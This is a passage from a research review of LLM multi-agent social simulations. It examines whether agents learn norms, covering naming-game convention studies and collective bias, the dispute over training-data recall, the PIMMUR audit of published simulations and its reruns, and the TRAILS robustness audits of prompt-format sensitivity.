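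Payoff reasoning explains o1-mini's behaviour more easily than Llama's, because an agent that contributes loses tokens unless others respond to its contribution. Llama's explanations mention both the size of the pool and the hope of influencing others' rewards and punishments. Researchers could test whether such an agent can learn a group's norm by placing one Llama agent among established free-riders in some groups and among generous contributors in others. If it gave 18 tokens in both, it would already have been generous before joining the group.

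### Taking the help away

Later studies supply some of the comparisons that CRSEC lacked. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) reuse CRSEC's format for storing norms. Their agents live in a simulated town with traffic lights and must decide whether, say, a fire justifies crossing on red. The model scores how legitimate a violation would be, and the harness instructs it to comply if the score falls below a threshold set for that character. Unlike Ren and colleagues, they also tested plain generative agents and a version without this check. Without it, the agents failed in the same ways as the plain agents, so their restraint evidently depended on the instruction. The agents didn't need to learn the rules, because the meaning of a red light was already encoded in the model.

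Simulations can also help agents by giving them the payoff formulas. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld these from agents in a fishing game, who had to infer the consequences of their catches from experience. The agents could punish one another at a cost, see how some of the others had fared, and vote each round on a group norm, which the harness then announced to everyone. Groups survived an average of 21 out of a possible 50 rounds across all conditions. They lasted 16.2 rounds with neither the vote nor information about others, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote.

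So the agents benefited mainly from an announced rule. Watching successful neighbours did little on its own, and in groups that started out selfish it could spread overfishing. An announced rule is close to a stated-norm control, and the comparison suggests that these agents followed a given rule more easily than they picked up good conduct from others. It is not a clean test of norm pickup, because the agents saw others' catches and earnings as well as their reactions. Results again differed widely between models. The longest-lasting groups in plentiful waters ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so o1-mini's failure to cooperate does not extend to reasoning models in general.

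Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, provide the most useful method for separating the effect of an instruction from the effect of other agents. They run each simulated world twice, once with a single behavioural rule added to the agents' profiles and once without, and keep everything else the same. In a world about generosity spreading from partner to partner, some of the rule's effects on contributions appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so the rule must have acted on each agent directly. In a public goods world, different phrasings of the same dislike of inequality pushed the outcome in opposite directions. The same procedure would suit CRSEC, which could be run with and without its planning prompt.

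A few simulations use neither payoffs nor prompts about handling norms. Anagnou and Salge discuss one by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in which GPT-4o agents were placed near a bar with no stated wish to go in. The agents began to use shared hashtags, which the researchers call an emergent norm, and some left the bar "for the collective good". But the setting is a well-known puzzle about a bar that is only pleasant when it is not too full, and the model may have recognised it. Shortening the name from "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" made no difference, but the model could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure. Anagnou and Salge's other main test would help here, by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and checking whether the hashtags survive.

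## Naming games: how groups of models settle on a shared word

The naming game leaves out nearly all of the characters, tasks and long conversations that simulated cafés and fisheries give agents, any of which may supply the norm that researchers hope to see emerge. Agents meet in pairs, each produces a name for the same thing, and researchers watch whether the whole group ends up using one name. Researchers have studied the game since the 1990s, first with simple programs and later with people.

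### Four agents and two words

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical rules. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step the program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, the meeting succeeds and both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise the listener adds the word to its list.

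Here is an invented game between Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan:

| Meeting | Speaker and listener | Word | Result | Listener's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada to Ben | bim | failure | bim |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | tok | failure | tok |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | bim | failure | tok, bim |
| 4 | Ada to Cleo | bim | success | bim |
| 5 | Cleo to Dan | bim | failure | tok, bim |
| 6 | Ben to Dan | bim | success | bim |

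After six meetings all four agents have only "bim", although none of them could see the whole group. The choice of word was luck, since if Cleo had been the speaker in the third meeting, Ben would have added "tok" and the group could have settled on that instead. In larger groups the number of meetings needed grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so four times as many agents need about eight times as many meetings.

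### Twenty-four models and ten letters

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025, *Science Advances*) replaced these simple agents with language models. Two agents, picked at random from a population of 24, each choose a letter from the same ten, with neither acting as speaker or listener. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The prompt contains these payoffs, an instruction to maximise the player's points, and a record of the agent's last five meetings with both players' choices. It describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2" and does not mention a population, although the partner usually changes from one meeting to the next.

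The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using one model per population. Populations of all four models settled on a shared letter. Three did so within about 15 population rounds (each agent plays once or twice per round on average), and Llama 2 took longer. In a typical run, several letters were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. Llama 3 also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 agents and with 2 to 26 letters to choose from.

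Nobody rewarded the agents for agreeing as a group, so group-wide agreement was a by-product of many attempts to match one partner. This resembles the classical game, although the choice of letter differs.

### A bias that needs a history

When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A, though each letter should win about equally often if all are equally good. They settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it before any interaction. This kind of shared bias makes a common pattern weak evidence of learning.

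When the only options were Q and M, all four models picked the two letters about equally often if they had no history. Yet groups settled on M in every run with two of the models and in most runs with the others. The last two columns of the table cover attempts to overturn an established letter.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q | Dissenters needed to overturn M |
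|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. (Claude's result is the weakest case, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.)

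Their measurements of Llama 3.1 show where the bias comes from. Suppose four agents, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, run on this model. Ada first meets Ben and says Q while he says M. Cleo meets Dan, and both say M. After a mismatch the model nearly always switches to its partner's letter, and after a match it nearly always repeats its own. So in the next round Ada probably says M, Ben says Q, and Cleo and Dan stay with M. If Ada then meets Cleo and Ben meets Dan, Ada and Cleo match but Ben and Dan don't. Ben has now failed to match twice, once with each letter, and his probability of choosing M next is 85%.

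If we swap the two letters throughout, so that Q has the early lead, Ben's probability of adopting the leading letter is only 45%. Such small differences accumulate over many meetings until the group settles on M.

Llama 3.1 therefore treats the two letters alike only when it has no history. Testing it with an empty memory misses the bias, as Flint Ashery and colleagues point out. The preference for M came from how the model already responds to certain histories, which playing in a group produced, and not from agents teaching it to each other. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning also developed a bias, so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause.

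The original team and a fourth author confirmed this in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They obtained the choice probabilities of four models in every possible memory state, then ran populations of simple programs that drew their choices from these probabilities. The results closely matched those of populations in which a language model made every choice. One model's choice probabilities in these memory states are therefore enough to predict what a population will do.

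They tried eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and found that interaction can strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Larger populations also had more predictable outcomes. Above a threshold that ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. Anagnou and Salge argue that such a population has no norm by their definition, because its history makes no difference to the outcome.

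### How many dissenters it takes

In the third part of the original study, Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how hard an established letter is to displace. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always say the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest such minority that converts the rest.

The share of dissenters needed to overturn an established word ranged from 2% to 67%, and M was harder to overturn than Q in three of the four models. Claude's 21% is close to the figure of about 25% from laboratory experiments with people. The 2% comes from one dissenter among 48 Llama 3 agents, which remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran that test only three times. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any dissenters.

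The dissenters' position in the network matters as much as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, again with choice probabilities taken from models. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the dissenters held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. So there seems to be no general tipping point for language models, and a match with the human figure in one setting may be a coincidence.

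### The argument over recall

Barrie and Törnberg object to the claim that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They first argue that the software reinforces successful words. In the classical game, two agents that match delete their other words, which makes them more likely to match on the same word again. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the study's code and conclude that picking the same word in later rounds is trivial for a model.

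Their second argument is that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end, and that the agents may only have been repeating this. They gave 14 models a description of the game and asked each ten times whether it resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting the final outcome, though many got it right. Flint Ashery and colleagues had tried random strings in place of letters and two other styles of prompt, but Barrie and Törnberg reply that disguising the words does not hide the structure of the game. They would be more convinced by an entirely new game, provided researchers also knew how people behave in it.

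In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original authors defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that sticking strongly to the last successful word can even prevent wider agreement. If Ada and Ben settled on Q for good while Cleo and Dan settled on M, the four would never agree.

The pruning objection looks weak for another reason. The original paper describes a prompt that lists an agent's last five meetings, including failures, and it reports separate measurements for agents that had just matched, depending on what happened in the meeting before that. An earlier failure was evidently still in the model's prompt after a match. Pruning also doesn't guarantee agreement. De Nobili and colleagues did hard-code pruning, leaving the model only a yes-or-no decision about each word it heard. At the lowest setting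 for randomness, 150 agents running on Microsoft's Phi-3 had still not agreed on a word after 175,000 meetings.

On recall, the reply points out that knowing the game rewards matching does not determine which letter will win. The models also seemed to have the wrong game in mind. When asked whether the description involved one opponent or a whole population, every tested model answered, all five times, that there was one opponent. So GPT-4.1's forecast of rapid agreement, which Barrie and Törnberg quote, apparently concerned two players. GPT-4.1 also said that rational players would lock in to their first success, but a population that did this would get stuck.

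This is a good argument against the idea that the agents follow a memorised script for the whole group. The measurements support it, because Llama 3.1 agents did not commit to one word. After one success with M and then one failure with a partner who said Q, the model switched to Q 84% of the time. But copying a recent partner is also a familiar way to play a coordination game, and the model may well have learned it from its training text.

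The reply also cites the committed minorities as evidence against recall. An agent that had memorised "stay with the established word" would not have given way to dissenters, so the agents must have been responding to their recent history. This argument is convincing, but it does not show where their way of responding came from. The reply counts the spontaneous switches in Llama 3.1 as further evidence against recall, since a player who knew the standard advice would have stayed with Q. But these switches are poor evidence that agents learn from one another, because every meeting those agents remembered had succeeded with Q and the model's bias still moved the population to M.

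Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergence". In the original study, a convention emerges if local meetings lead to group-wide agreement without central direction. This can happen even if each agent learned how to play entirely from its training text, just as it happens in the classical game, where a programmer writes the rules. Barrie and Törnberg want to know whether agents organise themselves as people do or merely repeat what they have read about people. The naming game experiments show emergence in the original study's sense, but they cannot answer this question.

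### Agreement before anyone has met

Later experiments help separate what the agents bring to the game from what they learn while playing. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Ten of the twelve models usually formed a convention. A model's ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict its behaviour in any of the games Bin Tareaf tried, which is evidence against the simplest version of the recall argument.

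But five of the models agreed suspiciously fast. Every one of their first twenty meetings was a match, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the software also used the first name whenever it could not read a reply. Bin Tareaf first took the result as evidence that the models were retrieving a convention instead of forming one, then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models now needed 75 to 129 meetings, so there was some real negotiation after all. They still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that they shared a preference for the name itself as well as its position. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.)

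Copies of a model can also agree without playing any rounds. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models open questions, such as naming a letter or a city, and offered a reward for matching the answer of another copy of the same model. The copies had no history and received no feedback, yet they agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the reward was for giving different answers, they still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. If a group of identical models quickly settles on a word, the models may therefore have mostly agreed before the game began.

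The best evidence that agents' choices depend on their interactions, rather than on a shared preference, comes from groups that failed to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first checked 2,000 opening choices and found no clear preference among the ten available letters. Each agent then played only with three fixed neighbours. In the more clustered networks, different neighbourhoods often kept different letters, even though around nine in ten meetings ended in a match. All the agents had the same model, instructions and payoffs, so a shared preference would have pushed every neighbourhood toward the same letter. The local differences must have come largely from whom each agent had met.

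Passaro and colleagues' simulations suggest that such effects are usually limited when there are only two words and the model favours one of them. The simulations compared four kinds of network and several population sizes. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under every condition. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o's probabilities led to "she" when everyone could meet everyone, but usually to "he" when each agent had only four neighbours.

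### What one agent picks up

The naming game's great advantage for studying norm pickup is that researchers can control what an agent experiences, which they rarely do in open sandboxes. After one round, a Llama 3.1 agent says M about 97% of the time if its partner said M and about 0.4% of the time if its partner said Q, averaged over what the agent itself said in that round. The agent's next choice therefore depends on what its partner did, since neither the prompt's instructions nor a general bias toward M can explain the gap.

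But the agent knows from the prompt that matching pays, and has to find out only which letter to use. Suppose it expects its next partner to say a given letter with probability p. Its expected score for choosing that letter is

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

If three of an agent's last five partners said M and two said Q, it can expect 40 points from M and 10 from Q. Game theorists call choosing M on this basis fictitious play, in which a player estimates what others will do from their recent choices and picks the best response. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this rule described their agents' choices better than one based on which letters had earned the agent most. So the agents need only keep a rough count of what their partners say, without working out that the group approves of M or disapproves of Q.

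The agents can't learn about approval from the penalty either. When an agent says Q in a population that says M, both players lose 50 points, whereas a sanction targets the one who broke the convention. Anagnou and Salge still count the shared letter as a norm, because the agents can affect one another's scores and different runs can end with different letters, but they stress that the experimenters introduced the stakes.

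An agent could also do well by imitation alone, since copying everything its last partner did would soon lead it to say the right letter. The game includes no decoy behaviour that would reveal such copying, and it never puts agents in a new situation where they would have to use the letter they learned to make a different choice.

A more complex naming game gives a better idea of how an agent might do with unfamiliar partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), two partners took turns describing abstract figures built from simple shapes, and whoever wasn't describing picked the matching figure from a grid. Pairs of GPT-5 agents were right 56% of the time in the first ten turns and 99% by the fourth set of ten, while pairs of people went from 81% to 93%. The agents' low initial accuracy suggests that they worked out the descriptions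 together rather than sharing them from the start.

When GPT-5 played with a person, the pair's accuracy started at 54% and reached only about 70%. The model tended to describe a figure's geometry, while people said things like "the ice skater". When it played with a copy of itself, GPT-5 kept descriptions that had worked more often than ones that had failed, but it showed no clear tendency to do this with a person. A prompt asking for short, human-sounding analogies restored that tendency and raised accuracy a little, but the mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people. Most naming games use copies of one model, so they probably make adapting to a group look easier than it would be for a newcomer that differs from its neighbours.

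## Audits and reruns of agent simulations

Several of the simulations above used prompts that hinted at the expected norm, or games that the model may have recognised. To find out how common such problems are, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 in *The PIMMUR Principles*, and reran five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed. Another team, at the University of Southern California, changed details that should not matter, such as prompt layout, and measured how much the results changed.

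### Six criteria

PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria, which the researchers drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers. (The 39 include the papers on CRSEC, GovSim, the naming game with 24 language models and the GPT-4 version of Axelrod's norms game.)

*Profile* requires agents to differ from one another, for instance in age, values or personality. *Interaction* requires them to respond to what other agents do, so a study fails this criterion if the experimenters just write into the prompt that ten others chose answer A. *Memory* requires agents to keep something from one round to the next. *Minimal-Control* rules out instructions that push agents toward the expected result. *Unawareness* means the model cannot identify which experiment it is in, and *Realism* means the researchers compared the outcome with data from real people.

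The coding rules for Profile and Memory were lenient. A study passed on Profile if its agents had any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a role or a background story, and on Memory if they had any record that lasted between rounds. For Minimal-Control, six recent language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, read each study's prompts alongside its stated goal. The study failed if at least three of them found content that could steer agents toward that goal. For Unawareness, the same six models read the instructions, and a study failed if at least three correctly named the social phenomenon under study.

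The table gives the share of studies that passed, for the whole audit and for the three categories closest to norm learning.

| Criterion | All studies (576) | Norms, compliance and sanctioning (13) | Emergence of norms, institutions and culture (27) | Open-ended societies (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 90.9% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 75.0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 55.6% | 81.0% | 100% |
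| Minimal-Control | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 87.5% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 0% |

Overall, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest did not publish enough information to be classified. For each criterion, the percentage in the table excludes studies that published too little to be judged on it, so Zhou and colleagues treat the percentages as upper limits.

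Open-ended societies, a category that includes Smallville and Moltbook, do best on Unawareness, presumably because a simulated town doesn't resemble any classic experiment. But most of them fail on Minimal-Control, as one might expect from Emergence World's prompts. The differences between columns are only suggestive, because the categories are small (the 37.5% seems to represent three studies out of eight) and the category for the emergence of norms also contains simulated elections.

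### How firm the main figures are

The six models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases on average, with individual rates between 60% and 72%. In the pilot review, older models did so in 50.8% of cases. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, although the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of studies.

However, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing. The test told the models to forget their earlier instructions and work out what the user was studying, which no agent in a simulation has to do. Bin Tareaf also found that a model's ability to name a game did not predict how it played. The 65.2% therefore measures how often recall is a possible explanation, and other evidence is needed to show whether it is the right one.

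The corresponding figure for Minimal-Control is much less certain. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of prompts steered agents toward the result, but GPT-5.6 objected to 72% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash to only 27%. When the researchers compared the models' judgments with human ones for 33 simulations, agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to object to personality descriptions, which human experts regard as a legitimate way to make agents differ. Steering is evidently common, but the audit is too imprecise to show whether it affects a third of studies or two-thirds.

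### Five experiments rerun

The reruns provide more direct evidence because they show how a result changes when the suspected flaw is removed. In the first, 30 agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed a false news story that the experimenters had planted with two of them. The original prompt told the agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should do the same. On average, 56% of agents believed the story at the end with this instruction, compared with 33% without it.

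Without the leading instruction, the agents relied more on what the model had learned in training. They asked for independent verification, and when the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents rejected it within five rounds in nearly every run. Removing a leading instruction therefore makes a simulation fairer, but the agents still have the knowledge the model gained in training.

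Another rerun concerned social balance theory, which holds that groups of three settle into stable patterns of friendship and hostility ("the enemy of my enemy is my friend"). In the original version, the prompt listed who liked whom and asked whether the agent's new opinion of another would be positive or negative. About 61% of the groups became balanced, and the agents often mentioned the theory by name in their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents personalities, had them infer the relationships from conversation and let them describe their opinions freely. The share of balanced groups fell to 34%. Agents that had befriended two agents hostile to each other often noticed the tension but stayed friends with both.

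The agents' explicit references to the theory are good evidence that recall contributed to the original result. But the rerun does not isolate the effect of recall, because the change that disguised the experiment also removed the list of relationships. An agent can hardly take sides if it doesn't know two others are enemies. The scoring also changed, since a sentiment-analysis program now converted each description into a positive or negative opinion.

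In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original prompt asked each agent to reword the message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed those words, the meaning drifted faster, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible.

The fourth experiment, on herd behaviour, comes closest to testing whether agents learn norms. An agent answers a multiple-choice question, learns that others chose differently and may switch. In the original study, the prompt listed the others' answers. In the rerun, the agent had to gather them from a conversation with peers instructed to favour a particular answer. It switched less often, and in some configurations the herd effect disappeared. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original effect was an artefact of a transparent prompt. Another possible explanation is that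 agents are less influenced by opinions they have to infer than by opinions set out in a list. A newcomer to a group usually has to infer what its members think, so a study that states their views in the prompt may overestimate how well an agent would adapt.

The fifth result held in the rerun. In the original simulation, newcomers to a social network chose friends from a list showing how many connections everyone had, and a few members became very popular. In the rerun, each newcomer chatted with every member and chose friends based on its impressions. A few members again became very popular, and the result no longer depended on shuffling the agents' names to cancel the model's bias toward some names.

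According to the paper's abstract, the reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" when simulations meet the criteria. In these five cases, three effects shrank, message drift sped up and one pattern held. That is still a poor record, but the researchers selected experiments that had violated Minimal-Control or Unawareness and had published complete code, so the five cannot show how many of the 576 results would change. None of the five was about norms, and they ran on models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini).

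### Which criteria matter for a newcomer

The audit is mainly about claims that use simulations to draw conclusions about human society. Zhou and colleagues exempt studies that only test whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. Tests of whether an agent can learn a norm are exempt for this reason, but some of the audit's criteria still apply to them.

Realism matters when agents stand in for people, but a study of whether agents learn a rule against hats at the table doesn't need its simulated town to match data from any human town. Researchers might want people to take the same test for comparison, but an agent can learn the rule without resembling them. Realism is also the criterion that studies fail most often, and the 91.1% includes any study that failed only on realism, so it overstates the problem for research on the agents themselves.

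Simulated populations also need varied profiles. In a newcomer test, the background agents can all have the same description, and so can the newcomers.

The newcomer needs memory, because it cannot apply a rule later if it doesn't remember it. It must also see how members respond to conduct, though experimenters may script those responses. Under the audit's coding, a study in which the newcomer only watches a recording of the group would fail on Interaction, even though a newcomer can learn a rule by watching someone else be scolded.

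Minimal-Control is the most important criterion here. If the prompt contains the rule or an instruction to adopt the group's customs, success may show only that the model follows the prompt. Unawareness matters too, but less than in a familiar game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a model that recognises the game may draw on how it is usually played. Because this town's rule was picked by coin toss, a model can't work it out just by recognising a test of norm learning. It may, however, look for a rule more carefully than it would in ordinary work, so its score would show what it can do when it looks carefully.

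### A persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

Prompts that pass all six criteria can still differ in layout, and the layout can matter a great deal. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and its partner got nothing.

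All the agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the paragraph to a list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but by only about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) published fuller results in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph and 23% with the list. The team also had each model play against four simple programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points, when a list or a table replaced the paragraph. The figures for the programs are averages over all four.

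| Model | List, against programs | List, against another agent | Table, against programs | Table, against another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The three versions differ slightly in content. The paragraph mentions "staying competitive" in passing, while the list and the table make it a separate instruction. That could make an agent more aggressive and might explain Gemini's results, which were about the same for the list and the table. It cannot explain the results for pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, which cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph. The software also counted any reply it could not parse, after one retry, as a defection, so a layout that produced more garbled replies would have made the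 agents look less cooperative.

Other changes had smaller effects. When the instructions described the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19 points. Presenting the history of play as a narrative instead of a table, or adding summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most 6 points.

### How a small difference grows

A slightly more aggressive reply may have no further consequences in a conversation with a single user, but in a simulation it enters another agent's prompt and affects that agent's next move, which then enters the first agent's prompt. Ye and colleagues call this the butterfly effect.

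An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent defects unprompted in 1% of rounds, and defects for the rest of the game once its partner has defected. Reformatting its persona raises the 1% to 10%. Against a program that always cooperates, its cooperation over ten rounds falls from 99% to 90%. When two such agents play each other, their cooperation falls from about 91% to 45%, because a single defection by either sets off lasting retaliation. Against a program that always defects, the same change would make little difference, because the agent stops cooperating after the first round.

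Interaction can also hide a difference. GPT-5.2 earned 2 more points per round against the always-cooperating program when its persona was written as a table rather than a paragraph, which is exactly what an agent gains by always defecting instead of always cooperating. Yet two GPT-5.2 agents with the same table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. The same agent would have looked ruthless when tested against the program and cooperative when paired with a copy of itself. Newcomer tests with scripted background agents have the same limitation. They measure how the newcomer behaves among those agents, and a whole society of such newcomers may behave differently.

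The researchers also changed the personas from bullet points to prose in a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, but responded to the same agent only 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement would probably occur between any two runs. More telling, agents with prose personas responded to other opinion groups more often, by 5 percentage points. After 15 rounds, assortativity, which measures how strongly agents favour others who share their opinion, was 0.194 lower. In the May version of the experiment, starting with more connections between like-minded agents changed assortativity by 0.145. The format of the personas therefore mattered at least as much as a social feature the simulation was meant to study. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the change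 to prose had no clear effect on assortativity.

### What the proposed audit covers

Ye and colleagues therefore propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which lists what researchers should vary before they trust a result. One part covers how the prompt presents a fixed set-up, including its layout, the order of instructions, the wording and the form in which agents see their history. The other part covers the set-up itself, including the model, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction, the network and the population size.

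On an accompanying "audit card", researchers state their claim, choose the variations and decide in advance what would count as preserving the result. They then report what changed and narrow the claim if necessary. How to interpret a change depends on the claim. If an echo chamber forms only when like-minded agents start out connected, the finding is limited to such networks. If it forms only when personas are written as bullet points, the finding depends on how the simulation was written, and the card's term for this is "implementation-sensitive".

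To audit CRSEC this way, for example, researchers would rewrite the characters and prompts of the café simulation in several equivalent ways, run it on several models, and check whether the smoking ban still spreads. If it did, the result would be robust, but the audit would not show whether the agents had learned the ban from one another or from the examples in their prompts.

TRAILS also does not cover the choice of measure. Project Sid's count of religious converts could be robust to every variation it includes and still show only which agents had used the word "spaghetti".

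An audit of a newcomer test should check the difference between towns with opposite rules, which would shrink if a layout made newcomers less attentive to scolding. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on their fake-news experiment. Rephrasing the prompts made agents more sceptical in general, but removing the confirmation-bias instruction still lowered belief by 16 points.

Audit results can also be unstable. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while the probability that an agent was active in a given round made no significant difference. In October, the same team found the reverse for the same model. The October analysis compared runs that shared a random seed, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the discrepancy suggests that 30 runs per condition are not always enough to establish which details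 matter.

### More control or more freedom

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that varying everything in TRAILS across several models would be too expensive for most research groups, so they suggest matching the effort to the claim. A simulation used only to generate ideas should at least give similar results with more than one prompt, seed and model. Causal claims need broader checks, and policy advice needs the broadest. Ye and colleagues also suggest that researchers start with the details most likely to undermine their claim, and list what they have not tested.

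In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) criticise simulations with predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success, which are nearly the opposite of an open town such as Smallville. They argue that real societies keep changing their own rules, so agents should be able to invent roles, institutions and values in worlds that change along with them. They call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced" and consider even hallucinations and memory failures worth studying, because these expose hidden assumptions in a design.

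An experiment that fixes the rule in advance cannot discover a norm that nobody had thought of, and the audit suggests that models seldom misidentify an open-ended society as a textbook experiment. But giving agents more freedom makes it harder to tell where a norm came from, as the disputed thefts in Emergence World's mixed town show. Chen and colleagues call for new ways to evaluate diversity, resilience, coordination and long-term innovation. A society could score well on all of these with norms its agents had learned in training. Open-ended simulations are better suited to finding candidate norms, which researchers can then test under controlled conditions.

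*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends simulation for a different purpose, as a substitute for human research subjects. It cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Both results concern how individuals respond to questions and experimental treatments, not how a group develops rules.

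Anthis and colleagues name five problems that the method still has to solve: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, human-like results produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. In one game, for example, players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Models almost always choose 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely around a median of 17. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false alarm does little harm. Ye and colleagues would allow similar uses after modest checks, so the two groups disagree less about present practice than their papers' titles suggest. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* adds that researchers should eventually test their findings on real problems to confirm or refute them.

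Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg consider validation the field's central challenge. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of the pair's critical review, language models make simulated people more lifelike but add new sources of uncertainty, including cultural bias, random variation, sensitivity to prompts and a decision process that nobody can inspect. Törnberg also co-wrote the objection that agents in naming games may be recalling their training data.

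None of these proposals removes what a model has already learned in training. Zhou and colleagues suggest running simulations on models trained only on historical text, which might remove part of it. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and knowledge that stops at 1930, so it should contain no information about social experiments devised after that. Its training text would still include a great deal about manners, queues and tipping.

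## Learning agents that start without knowledge of human norms

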